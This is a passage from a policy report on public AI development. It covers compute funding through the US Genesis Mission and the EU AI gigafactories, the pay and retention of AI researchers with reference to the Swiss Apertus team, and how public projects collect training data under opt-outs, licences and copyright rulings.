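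Still, donated credits give researchers current hardware without the years of planning that a new machine takes, and they can include models that no public body could build. They also bring companies into the research. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that large teams had to include an industry partner to apply for the July awards, and that 157 companies and 142 universities took part.

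Gil has spoken of a gap in the US government's own AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press. Credits can cover such a gap for a few years, but they don't leave the government with a machine it can use after they run out.

#### A public model with private computing power

For one Genesis project, a company is providing the computing power and training the model. In July 2026 the Energy Department and the American start-up Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, a language model for scientific research with roughly a trillion parameters. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the chips, trains the model and builds the software around it, while scientists at the national laboratories choose the problems, supply data and test the results.

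The department also invited universities, companies and other laboratories to contribute scientific text and code for pretraining, and worked examples, research software and tests for post-training. Applicants for the first round had until mid-August to propose pretraining data, and those selected had to deliver it two weeks later, according to the Department of Energy. This schedule was very fast for public research and probably favoured groups whose data were already in order.

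Arcee planned to release the model's weights, a technical report and public demonstrations by the end of 2026. If it releases only these, the model will be open-weight rather than fully open, so a laboratory could keep a fixed version and adapt it but could not repeat Arcee's training.

Under this arrangement, the laboratories do not need to secure a long run on thousands of chips, which is the hardest thing to get through the allocation system. However, they have little say over the training schedule and gain less experience of training large models themselves. Reflection AI, which like Arcee is an American developer of open-weight models, also agreed in May 2026 to provide models to the national laboratories, as Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported.

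### Guaranteed purchases in the European Union

In July 2026, EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". Companies will lead the projects and finance construction, while the European Union and its member states promise to buy computing time once the centres open. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

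Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes three large sites with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each and four medium sites with at least 75,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Early reports had put the minimum at 100,000 for every site. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, or around €50,000 per chip.

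#### €10 billion or €1 billion

Some reports put the public contribution at €10 billion, while others noted that only about €1 billion was committed. Both figures are correct, but they count different things. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains how the funding works. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which ends in 2027, and envisages another €4 billion from the next one, which it has yet to adopt. Member states must at least match the EU's money. The calculation is therefore:

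(€1 billion + €4 billion) from the EU + at least €5 billion from member states = at least €10 billion

The initial phase includes only the first €1 billion and the states' matching money, so near-term public funding totals about €2 billion. The states' part was not complete by November. EuroHPC then moved one of the call's two deadlines to February 2027 so that all the states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

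Private investors are supposed to provide the remaining €20 billion. The EU's own purchases may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. This cap fits the overall figures, since €5 billion is about 17 percent of €30 billion. In return, public authorities receive a guaranteed share of the computing time. They take less risk during construction than if they built their own machine, because they pay only when the centre works. However, they commit to buying time years before they know what it will be worth, and the price of a given amount of computing usually falls as chips improve.

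#### The case for gigafactories and the objections

The Commission's main argument is that Europe depends too heavily on foreign companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe" (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). A Commission report from June 2026 found that the five largest cloud providers in the EU were all American, and warned that this dependence could expose European data to foreign governments and interrupt services. Guaranteed public purchases are meant to persuade investors to build in Europe, where electricity can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

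Open Future, a European think tank, doubts that the plan will reduce this dependence. Public purchases will fill only part of each centre, so the operators must find other large customers. The rules allow those customers to be global cloud companies, whose services inside the centre may be exempt from some of the conditions on European control. The companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

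The think tank also objects to the assumption that Europe will need so many chips in so few places. The EU steers its developers towards AI that needs very large centres by paying for those centres before the demand exists. A university that wants to adapt small models or compare training methods might gain more from extra time on existing machines.

Both objections have some force, but neither rules out a benefit for public research. The tender requires bidders who start with a few large customers to show how they will widen their customer base, although their plans may fail if European demand stays weak. Europe would still depend on foreign chips. Virtually every AI chip in European data centres comes from suppliers outside the EU, according to a Commission official's presentation, *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026). Even a European owner that controls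 who uses its machine therefore cannot be sure of being able to buy the next one.

#### What public projects could gain

EuroHPC expected to select the sites in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months, so the first would open around the second half of 2028. If the sites use chips about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, such as Nvidia's B200, the minimum of 600,000 would equal about 1.5 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

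For a single public project, though, the change could be large. If public buyers received a third of the computing time, in line with their share of the planned investment, they would control the equivalent of about 33,000 chips at one of the large sites. A project using all of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026, in about five weeks, compared with nine months on the whole of Alps. But the public buyers would have to give that project their entire share for those five weeks, and the gigafactories are also supposed to serve public authorities, start-ups and other researchers.

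## Recruiting and keeping AI researchers on public pay

Companies in the United States and Canada hire about twice as many new AI PhDs as universities do, but the universities' share has grown since 2022. Public research bodies can therefore recruit AI researchers despite paying much less. Retaining them from one model to the next may be harder. Of the 12 people who pretrained Switzerland's first Apertus models, only three contributed to the next version, compared with 14 of the 16 who worked on the computing infrastructure.

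### Pay at universities and companies

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs in computing. Its pay figures are based on July 2025 salaries from 134 departments.

| Post in computer science | Median, public universities | Median, private universities |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | $129,000 | $147,000 |
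| Associate professor | $145,000 | $166,000 |
| Full professor | $201,000 | $230,000 |
| Teaching professor | $108,000 | $135,000 |

Pay also depends on the type of university. Full professors at the most research-intensive universities earned a median of $211,000, a third more than the $159,000 in the next tier. For assistant professors, the difference was only 13 percent. Second-tier universities can therefore lose senior staff to richer universities as well as to companies.

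How much more companies pay depends on the comparison. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) put the total pay of AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000, nearly three times the $113,000 it gave for the average computer science professor. That $335,000 is 2.6 times the 2025 median salary of an assistant professor at a public university and 1.7 times that of a full professor. Company pay has probably risen since 2024, so these ratios may be too low.

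Public and private pay figures also include different things. Total company pay usually includes bonuses and shares, and the shares can lose value before an employee can sell them. American professors often receive a salary for nine months of the year and can add summer pay from research grants.

Public employers cannot come close to matching private pay for the most sought-after researchers. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) described reports that Meta had offered some experienced researchers seven- and eight-figure sums. Ten million dollars, the smallest eight-figure sum, is about 50 years of pay for a full professor at the public median. Companies were also offering some new PhDs with no professional experience the kind of pay that used to go to directors and executives.

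Junior researchers also face a pay gap. In every broad field, people who received US doctorates in 2024 expected higher median pay in industry than in academic jobs. Postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after the PhD, expected the least in every field except mathematics and statistics.

Inflation has made the problem slightly worse. Average pay for full-time faculty in all subjects rose 2.3 percent between fall 2024 and fall 2025, while prices rose 2.7 percent, according to The EDU Ledger's *AAUP Report*.

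### Where new AI PhDs go

The widely repeated figure that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs join companies dates from 2020. Stanford HAI has since published data up to 2024 for the United States and Canada, based on the Taulbee Survey.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 48% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
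| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The number of graduates entering these three sectors grew by 80 between 2022 and 2024, and academia accounted for 66 of the increase. Companies hired almost the same number in 2024 as in 2022. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the common view of a "brain drain" from universities.

The data support that conclusion only for first jobs. Someone who takes an academic post in 2024 may join a company in 2026, and a count of graduates does not show whether companies hired the strongest ones. It is also unclear whether more graduates preferred academia or companies had no more jobs for them.

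Government recruits very few AI researchers. Nine graduates joined in 2024, fewer than half the number on the core team behind the latest Apertus models.

Some departments do not respond to the survey, and its average response rate among US institutions is 73 percent, compared with more than 90 percent for the federal survey of new doctorates, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The federal survey nevertheless has similar results for computing as a whole. Among 2024 graduates with a definite job other than a postdoc, 63 percent were going to industry, 30 percent to academia and 2 percent to government, according to NCSES, the US statistical agency for science and engineering. About 61 percent of the academic jobs were on the tenure track, which can lead to a permanent professorship, so fewer than one in five of these graduates were going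 to tenure-track jobs.

The supply of doctoral graduates may soon shrink. Departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in the latest year, 16 percent more than the year before. But new doctoral enrolment fell 15 percent in 2025, and the students who started that year will mostly finish around 2030.

In 2024, 55 percent of those who earned US doctorates in AI software subjects were not US residents, so a laboratory that may hire only citizens can choose from less than half of these graduates. Stanford HAI expects the government's visa policies to reduce the number of foreign students. According to its data on authors and inventors, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89 percent since 2017.

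### Professors who leave for companies

Losing a professor can affect a department for longer than losing a graduate, because professors supervise new researchers and apply for the grants that pay them. Stanford HAI wrote in its 2024 brief that the net flow of talent from universities to companies had doubled "in recent years", and attributed the departures to pay and to better access to computing power.

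Recent staff counts are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Among departments that the Computing Research Association tracked from one year to the next, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6 percent in 2025, the number of full professors 5.4 percent, and the number of associate professors only 1.1 percent. These figures cover all of computing, and retirements or hiring freezes could explain part of the fall. Departments also expected to expand their hiring of assistant professors the following year.

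Fortune interviewed engineering professors and department chairs at Johns Hopkins, Chicago, Northwestern and New York University and found that they disagreed about whether a brain drain was under way.

To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow the students and publications of departments that lost an AI professor and compare them with those of similar departments that did not. The comparison could still mislead if companies tend to recruit from departments that are already growing quickly. A count of professors also weights every departure equally, although one can matter far more than another. A department that loses its only specialist in training large models may have to give up the subject, while a larger group can divide the students among the remaining professors.

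### The people who built Apertus

The technical reports for both generations of Apertus list contributors by name and task. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists 102 people: three leaders, a core team of 17, 70 other contributors and 12 advisors, two of them from a law firm. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists 131 for version 1.5, including a core team of 23.

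Everyone in both core teams belonged to ETH Zurich or EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Two of the three leaders are professors, and the third is a research scientist. Neither report gives job titles for the other members, so the number of students is unknown. At least one core member, Yixuan Xu, completed a master's thesis at EPFL in 2025, the year of the first release.

The project could draw on an unusually large pool of people. It belongs to the Swiss AI Initiative, which involved more than 800 researchers in 2025, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. Switzerland also has about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, the highest rate among the countries Stanford HAI compared, while the United States has 65. A country with fewer specialists might struggle to assemble a similar team.

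The next table tracks the contributors to the first models by task. People who worked on several tasks appear in more than one row.

| Task in the first project | People | Also named in the second report |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 | 3 |
| Pretraining data | 25 | 5 |
| Post-training | 35 | 13 |
| Evaluation | 19 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 14 |

Six of the 17 members of the first core team were still in it for version 1.5. Two others had become ordinary contributors, and the second report does not mention the remaining nine. Fifteen of the 23 people in the new core team had not contributed to the first models.

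These numbers probably overstate how much knowledge the project lost. All three leaders stayed, and so did the two key contributors to the pretraining data. The second team extended existing models instead of training new ones, so it needed fewer people for pretraining. The people who left the lists may have graduated, joined a company or moved to another project at the same university.

Post-training, by contrast, grew from 35 people to 50. Thirty of them built practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as programming problems with answers that a computer can check. This work divides easily into small pieces, which probably suits students who have only a few months to spare.

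#### A comparison with Google's Gemma

Private developers have high turnover between models too. The reports on Google's open-weight Gemma models also list the people who worked on them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reproduce the author lists of the first Gemma report (2024) and the Gemma 3 report (2025) in their bibliography.

| Project | People named in the first report | Also named in the later report | Share |
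|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 1 to 1.5 | 102 | 44 | 43% |
| Gemma, 1 to 3 | 107 | 38 | 36% |

By this measure, Apertus kept slightly more of its people than Gemma did. But a researcher who leaves Gemma may work on another Google model and still answer former colleagues' questions, while a student who graduates may be much harder to reach, particularly after joining a competitor.

The author lists also give a rough idea of team size. Gemma 3 lists about 210 authors, including senior executives, Apertus 1.5 names 131 people, and Ai2's Olmo 2 lists only about 40. These lists omit some support staff and include people who contributed very little, so they measure hours worked poorly. But they suggest that a public project can assemble enough people to build a model and has more trouble keeping experienced ones.

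### Engineers who can run thousands of chips

The rarest skill in such a team is probably keeping one training program running across thousands of chips, though the evidence for this is indirect. The typical published project on foundation models used four chips, according to Hao and colleagues, while the first Apertus models trained on up to 4,096. A researcher can therefore complete a PhD in AI without running a large job, and a university needs access to a very large machine to teach the skill.

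In Switzerland, the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, supplied most of this expertise. Its staff made up 13 of the 70 ordinary contributors to the first models, and 11 of them returned for version 1.5. Xu and colleagues list 15 people under infrastructure, all of whom work at CSCS, and seven under pretraining.

The centre's staff may have stayed because they look after the machine for all its users, so their jobs do not end when a model is finished. A project that relies on a permanent centre for infrastructure can replace students and postdocs who leave without relearning how the machine behaves. The centre's staff also learn from each large run and can pass on what they learn to the next group of researchers. However, engineers who support a large AI project have less time for the centre's other users.

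When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company or trains on donated credits, the supplier's engineers repair the hardware. The laboratory usually still needs people who can adapt its training program to thousands of chips and work out why a run has failed.

Public centres may now find it easier to hire beginners. Employment among the youngest US software developers has fallen since 2024, even though overall AI hiring has grown, and Stanford HAI links the weak entry-level market to the automation of programming tasks. The number of master's graduates in AI software subjects rose 82 percent between 2022 and 2024. A centre with a large computer could train some of these graduates as engineers, but companies would also want to hire them once they had experience.

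### What public employers can offer

#### Higher salaries

A special pay scale is the most direct remedy. If a university pays the 23 members of a core team $129,000 each, the median for an assistant professor at a public university, raising their pay to $335,000 each would increase the annual bill from about $3.0 million to $7.7 million. The extra $4.7 million would buy about 1.6 million GPU-hours at cloud prices and is about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

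A national programme could afford such a supplement for one team, but hardly for every AI researcher in the country. Large pay differences could also cause resentment among colleagues in other fields. $335,000 would still not match the largest private offers, so the scale would work best for people already inclined to stay.

Many AI researchers seem open to academic work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people with AI PhDs from American universities, and 75 percent said they would consider an academic job. The survey is several years old and measured interest, not how many would accept a particular offer. But it suggests that a university does not always have to match a company's pay in full. A partial supplement for the few engineers and researchers whom a project would struggle to replace would cost much less than a new pay scale for the whole team.

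#### Access to chips

For some researchers, computing power may be a better use of the money than higher pay. The Swiss AI Initiative has more than 20 million GPU-hours a year on the Alps supercomputer, or about 25,000 for each of its 800 researchers. That is equivalent to nearly three chips running all year, and would cost $75,000 at the cloud price of $3 per GPU-hour.

The Swiss average is within the usual academic range of one to eight chips, but some researchers receive far more because large projects such as Apertus take a big share. The attraction for researchers is therefore probably the chance to join one very large project.

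Apertus attracted 15 new core members after its first release. But Switzerland also has well-known universities and many AI specialists, and their influence cannot be separated from that of the supercomputer. Comparing similar departments before and after some of them gained access to a supercomputer would provide better evidence.

#### Freedom to publish

Researchers at a public body can usually publish what they learn, while most leading companies keep their training methods secret. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 20 papers connected with the first Apertus models, on subjects from data selection to the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters. According to EPFL, Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, called its full openness a key factor in attracting talent. His view is informed, but he has an interest in promoting the project and offered no measurements.

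Publication also makes researchers more attractive to companies by demonstrating their skill. Openness may therefore help a public body recruit people without helping it keep them. But it reduces the damage when they leave, because new members can study the published code and training recipes. This must have helped Apertus 1.5, whose core team of 23 included 15 newcomers.

#### Joint appointments, secondments and fellowships

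Under a joint appointment, a professor works part of the week for a company and stays in a university post. The university keeps a supervisor it might otherwise have lost but gets less of that person's time. It also has to make sure that students remain free to publish and do not work for the company unpaid.

A secondment, which lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed period, is most useful for skills that universities cannot easily teach, such as running very large training jobs. Microsoft's contribution to the Genesis Mission is similar, since it includes $20 million for engineering and other support. If all of that paid for engineers at $335,000 a year each, it would fund about 60 person-years of work. The laboratories could lose this help when the programme ends, unless their own staff have learned from the visiting engineers.

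Fellowships pay a researcher for a fixed term and can bring in people who do not want a permanent public job. They are quick to set up but do little for continuity, since someone on a two-year fellowship may arrive in the middle of one project and leave in the middle of the next. A public body could reduce this problem by timing fellowships to match its projects, or by offering permanent jobs to the fellows it most wants to keep.

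### How universities benefit from movement to industry

Well-paid jobs in companies help universities recruit students. In the CSET survey, 48 percent of AI PhDs named future job opportunities as a top reason for choosing an American programme, second only to the quality of education, which 82 percent named. The annual number of computer science doctorates grew by about half in the five years to 2025, while companies were hiring heavily. Other causes may have contributed to that growth, and it may not last because enrolment has recently fallen.

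Universities also gain methods from researchers who work with companies. Matteo Pagliardini of EPFL and two researchers at Apple developed AdEMAMix, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. Apertus used it along with other changes that together made training 30 to 40 percent more efficient in the project's smaller experiments. Pagliardini then helped pretrain the first Apertus models.

Researchers can also bring experience back to public projects. Valentina Pyatkin worked on Ai2's Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 models before joining the core team for Apertus 1.5, where she contributed to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ai2 is a nonprofit, so this is only a partial example of hiring from the private sector, but a public body could recruit from companies in the same way. It would have the best chance with people who have already earned enough to accept a lower salary, or who want to publish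 their work again.

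## Collecting training data as a public body

The Swiss team behind Apertus removed text from websites whose owners refuse AI crawlers, and lost about 8 percent of its English text and 4 percent of its text in other languages. Small test models trained with and without such text scored almost the same on general knowledge. Respecting refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly, though it may have a larger effect in fields such as medicine. Companies have a larger advantage in data that outsiders cannot download, such as their users' conversations. Public institutions hold data that companies lack, including health records and court archives, but often cannot release it.

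### The Apertus data pipeline

Hernández-Cano and colleagues started from datasets that anyone can download instead of crawling the web for training text themselves. Most of these datasets come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages dating back to 2008. The largest source, FineWeb-2, covers 1,811 languages. Other sources supplied computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia articles and translated European Parliament debates. The team then applied a series of filters.

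| Step | What the team did | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Website opt-outs | Removed the pages of sites that block AI crawlers | 8% of English tokens, 4% of multilingual tokens |
| Personal information | Replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers | None, because the surrounding text stayed |
| Toxic text | Removed the documents with the highest toxicity scores in nine languages | 5% of documents in each language |
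| Quality | Kept the best third, and later the best tenth, of web text in 20 languages other than English | 67% to 90% |
| Licences | Kept only code with permissive licences and post-training data open to commercial use | No token count |

Quality filtering removed far more text than the opt-outs did. A project that already discards most of the web can lose a few percent more without much harm, unless the best text is concentrated on sites that opt out.

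#### Applying opt-outs to old crawls

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors may not fetch. A site that does not want to supply AI training data can use it to block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, or Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Common Crawl follows the version of the file in place when it visits, so if a newspaper first blocked CCBot in 2024, its articles from 2019 are still in the archive.

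The Swiss Apertus team applied websites' current crawler restrictions to text from old crawls. It ranked web domains by the amount of text they supplied and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 for blocks on the crawlers of 11 organisations. If a site blocked even one organisation, such as OpenAI, the team removed the site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This reduced the main English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion.

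If a site had no robots.txt file or had gone offline, the team kept its text. The filter therefore removes only text whose owners are known to have refused, and keeps text whose owners never expressed a view. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Excluding the known refusals removed about 2 percent of the collection, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96 percent.

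European Union law supports the opt-out approach. Its copyright directive allows text mining of lawfully accessible content unless the owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. The directive also has an exception for scientific research, from which owners cannot opt out. A university might rely on this exception for an experiment, but relying on it is harder to justify for a model that companies may use commercially. The Apertus team chose to respect the opt-outs.

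An opt-out does not always reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Platforms and hosting companies had set 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs by default. When a supplier's software opts sites out automatically, 60 to 95 percent of its sites are opted out, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners have to turn the setting on. A filter like the Swiss one cannot distinguish an opt-out chosen by an author from one set by default in an online shop's software.

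#### Alarms at internet providers

To check websites' current opt-outs, researchers fetched robots.txt files on a large scale from inside the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS, which has a 400-gigabit-per-second internet connection. The traffic unexpectedly looked to outside internet providers like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with requests until it fails.

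The alerts could have led the providers to block the centre's addresses. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this would have cut off outside services that researchers in other sciences at the centre depend on. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring. A project at a shared centre puts every other user's connection at risk, whereas a company that runs its own crawler can give it separate addresses and staff.

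#### Personal information, licences and memorisation

The team searched for personal information with pattern-matching rules. These rules work well for email addresses and bank account numbers, which have fixed forms, but they miss names and descriptions of a person's illness. The team did not apply the rules to mathematics and code because they produced too many false positives.

For post-training data, the team required licences that allow redistribution and commercial use. It also checked the components of datasets compiled from other datasets, since a permissive licence on the whole does not make every part permissive. It excluded material under "share-alike" licences, which require users to release adaptations under the same terms.

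To measure the effect of the licence filter, the team fine-tuned a partly trained 8-billion-parameter Apertus on Tulu 3, a set of examples from Ai2, with and without the filter. With the filter, the average of the 13 test scores the team published fell from 0.466 to 0.435, or about 7 percent, although the text of the technical report gives the loss as 5.8 percent. The average of 11 of those scores did not change. The other two came from versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on school and professional subjects, and the score on the stricter version halved. The filter may therefore have removed examples that taught the model how to set out its answers.

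The team also changed the training method to keep the model from memorising text word for word. During pretraining, the model skips about 2 percent of tokens when learning to predict the next one. A sliding window of 50 tokens determines which ones it skips, so it skips the same tokens each time a passage recurs and never learns the complete passage. When the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times, the method largely prevented the model from reciting them.

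The team published the scripts that rebuild the dataset. For Apertus 1.5, it added a public list of every source with its version and licence. Outsiders can use this record to check whether the team followed its own rules.

### What opt-outs cost in model quality

The main experiment comes from Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), a group that includes all three leaders of Apertus. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages chosen for their educational value, and a second on the same collection without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers to see what would happen if the whole news industry opted out.

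| Training data | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 |

The second model's slight lead comes from one test of everyday reasoning, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without that test, it would be 0.3 points behind. The group reports only one model for each dataset, so differences this small could be due to chance. On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on statements altered to mislead it.

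The loss is small partly because websites copy one another. Documents that shared a long passage with the *New York Times* made up 0.354 percent of the full collection and still made up 0.267 percent after the researchers removed the opted-out sites, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. This copying helps the developer, but it means opting out only partly protects a publisher.

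Medicine was the exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites, then trained it on another 100 billion that included opted-out medical sites. It scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical papers, compared with 61.4 for a model that continued training without those sites, and 46.9 on questions about public health and science, compared with 44.5. Adding back news or mathematics sites had no consistent effect. The medical sites made little difference in a shorter version of the experiment, so their benefit may appear only after long training.

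That possibility limits how far the experiment's results apply to large models. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 400 times as many operations as the group's longest run. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the loss in performance from opt-outs might change with scale, or as more owners refuse.

Average scores may also hide a loss of rare facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised test of factual knowledge, dropped 809 of 2,664 questions (30 percent) because their reference websites had opted out of AI training. The test favours obscure facts that appear on only a few websites. When a specialist site opts out, a model can still learn the capital of France from thousands of other pages, but it may have no other source for a detail that only that site records.

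### The data mix of Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium with EU funding. According to its paper *Prelude 9B*, its first model has about 9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. About 80 percent of the training data is English text, mathematics and code, and the other 20 percent covers about 35 other languages.

If those languages shared the 2 trillion tokens equally, each would have less than 60 billion. About 40 percent of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens were allocated to languages other than English. Developers commonly use a high share of English because good English text is plentiful and some of what a model learns from it carries over to other languages, but this leaves fewer tokens for the languages a European project is meant to serve.

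Like the Swiss team, OpenEuroLLM relied on existing datasets, including collections from Ai2 and other open projects, and Nemotron-CC, which Nvidia made from Common Crawl. It probably chose Nemotron-CC for its quality. *Open-Sci-Ref 0.01*, from LAION, a German nonprofit that builds open datasets, compared several collections by training the same kinds of model on each, and the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC was consistently the best. That part mixes real web pages with text generated by language models.

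Apertus 1.5 also uses two Nvidia data collections, which made up 22 percent of the text-only data in the final stage of its main pretraining. Public bodies thus depend on Nvidia for some of their best free data as well as for their chips. The dependence on data is milder, since a project can keep a copy of a dataset even if Nvidia stops updating it.

### Text with open licences

Some projects go further and use only text whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected about 1 trillion tokens of English text this way from 30 sources, such as research papers, patents, court decisions and transcribed videos. *Common Corpus* (2026), by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, describes a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens.

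| Collection or model | Tokens | Languages | Rule for including text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | about 1 trillion | English | Open licence or public domain |
| Common Corpus | about 2 trillion | Many, at least 10 billion tokens in nine | Open licence or public domain |
| Prelude 9B | about 10 trillion | About 35 | Openly available datasets |
| Apertus | 15 trillion | 1,811 | Openly available, minus known opt-outs |
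| Recent open-weight models | 14 to 36 trillion | Varies | Mostly undisclosed |

Finding out who owns a text is the hardest part of this work. People often repost a copyrighted work under a free licence they have no right to grant, a practice called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues therefore left out several well-known datasets, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. For ordinary web pages, they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a Creative Commons notice on a page may apply only to a single photograph.

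The two projects applied different licensing standards. Common Corpus includes data from OpenAlex, whose licence information Kandpal and colleagues consider unreliable. They also found that models trained on their own collection, the Common Pile, performed substantially better than models trained on Common Corpus. The Common Pile has much more English, however, so the comparison may be a poor guide to performance in other languages.

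To test their data, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which used similar amounts of computing power. The Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that openly licensed text is enough to train a competent small model, but not that it is enough for a frontier model.

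The larger run probably had to repeat much of its text, and a model learns less each time it sees the same text. To train on 15 trillion tokens, a project would have to go through all of Common Corpus more than seven times. More selective mixtures may help. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported that MixtureVitae, a permissively licensed dataset it helped develop, matches or beats FineWeb-Edu and another strong web collection, particularly in mathematics and code.

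Open collections also add text that web crawls miss. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a standard web dataset, and found less than 2 percent of pages overlapped. Many public documents are long PDF files or scans that web crawlers handle badly. A public body could therefore combine these collections with filtered web text.

### What private developers hold

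Companies can download the same web pages as public projects, and they also have data that never appears on the public web, such as most of their users' conversations. Public projects have only samples of such conversations. Of the 4.2 million examples used to fine-tune the first Apertus models, about 299,000 came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Some companies also buy access to archives. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5 percent of the websites it examined blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Some news sites had blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner had a licensing agreement. A public project that respects opt-outs can't collect the text that the paying company still gets from such a site. Public bodies could buy licences too, but a publisher that sells its archive is unlikely to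 let a fully open project release the text for free.

Companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and grade a model's answers. If a laboratory wanted 10,000 worked problems and each took a specialist two hours at $100 an hour, the bill would be $2 million, or about 15 percent of the cost of pretraining Apertus at cloud prices. A well-funded public programme could afford that once, but companies can commission new problems whenever they find a weakness in a model.

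Public projects can use digitised books, but mostly old ones. The Common Pile includes American books that are out of copyright because they were published before 1929. To help Apertus handle long documents, the Swiss team used about 20 billion tokens from public-domain books published after 1900. Court records from a lawsuit by three authors show that Anthropic, by contrast, bought and scanned millions of printed books.

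#### Copyright cases

In that lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The judge also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the claims over pirated copies.

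Another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June 2025, because the authors had not shown that the company's training harmed the market for their books. The judge added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The *New York Times* similarly alleges in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft that ChatGPT can repeat its articles word for word. These cases suggest that how a developer obtains its copies, and whether its model reproduces them, can matter as much as the training itself.

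Anthropic's settlement was more than 100 times the cost of pretraining Apertus. A university could not risk a settlement of that size, so it has a stronger reason than a large company to avoid legally doubtful data.

Public projects are also easier to challenge, because anyone can inspect the data they publish. Langlais and colleagues list several datasets and models that their makers withdrew after complaints. One was GEITje, a Dutch language model whose developer took it down to avoid a legal dispute over its training data. Each withdrawal prevents other researchers from repeating experiments that used the material. A company that keeps its data secret avoids this scrutiny, at least until a court orders it to disclose it.

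### Data in which public bodies lead

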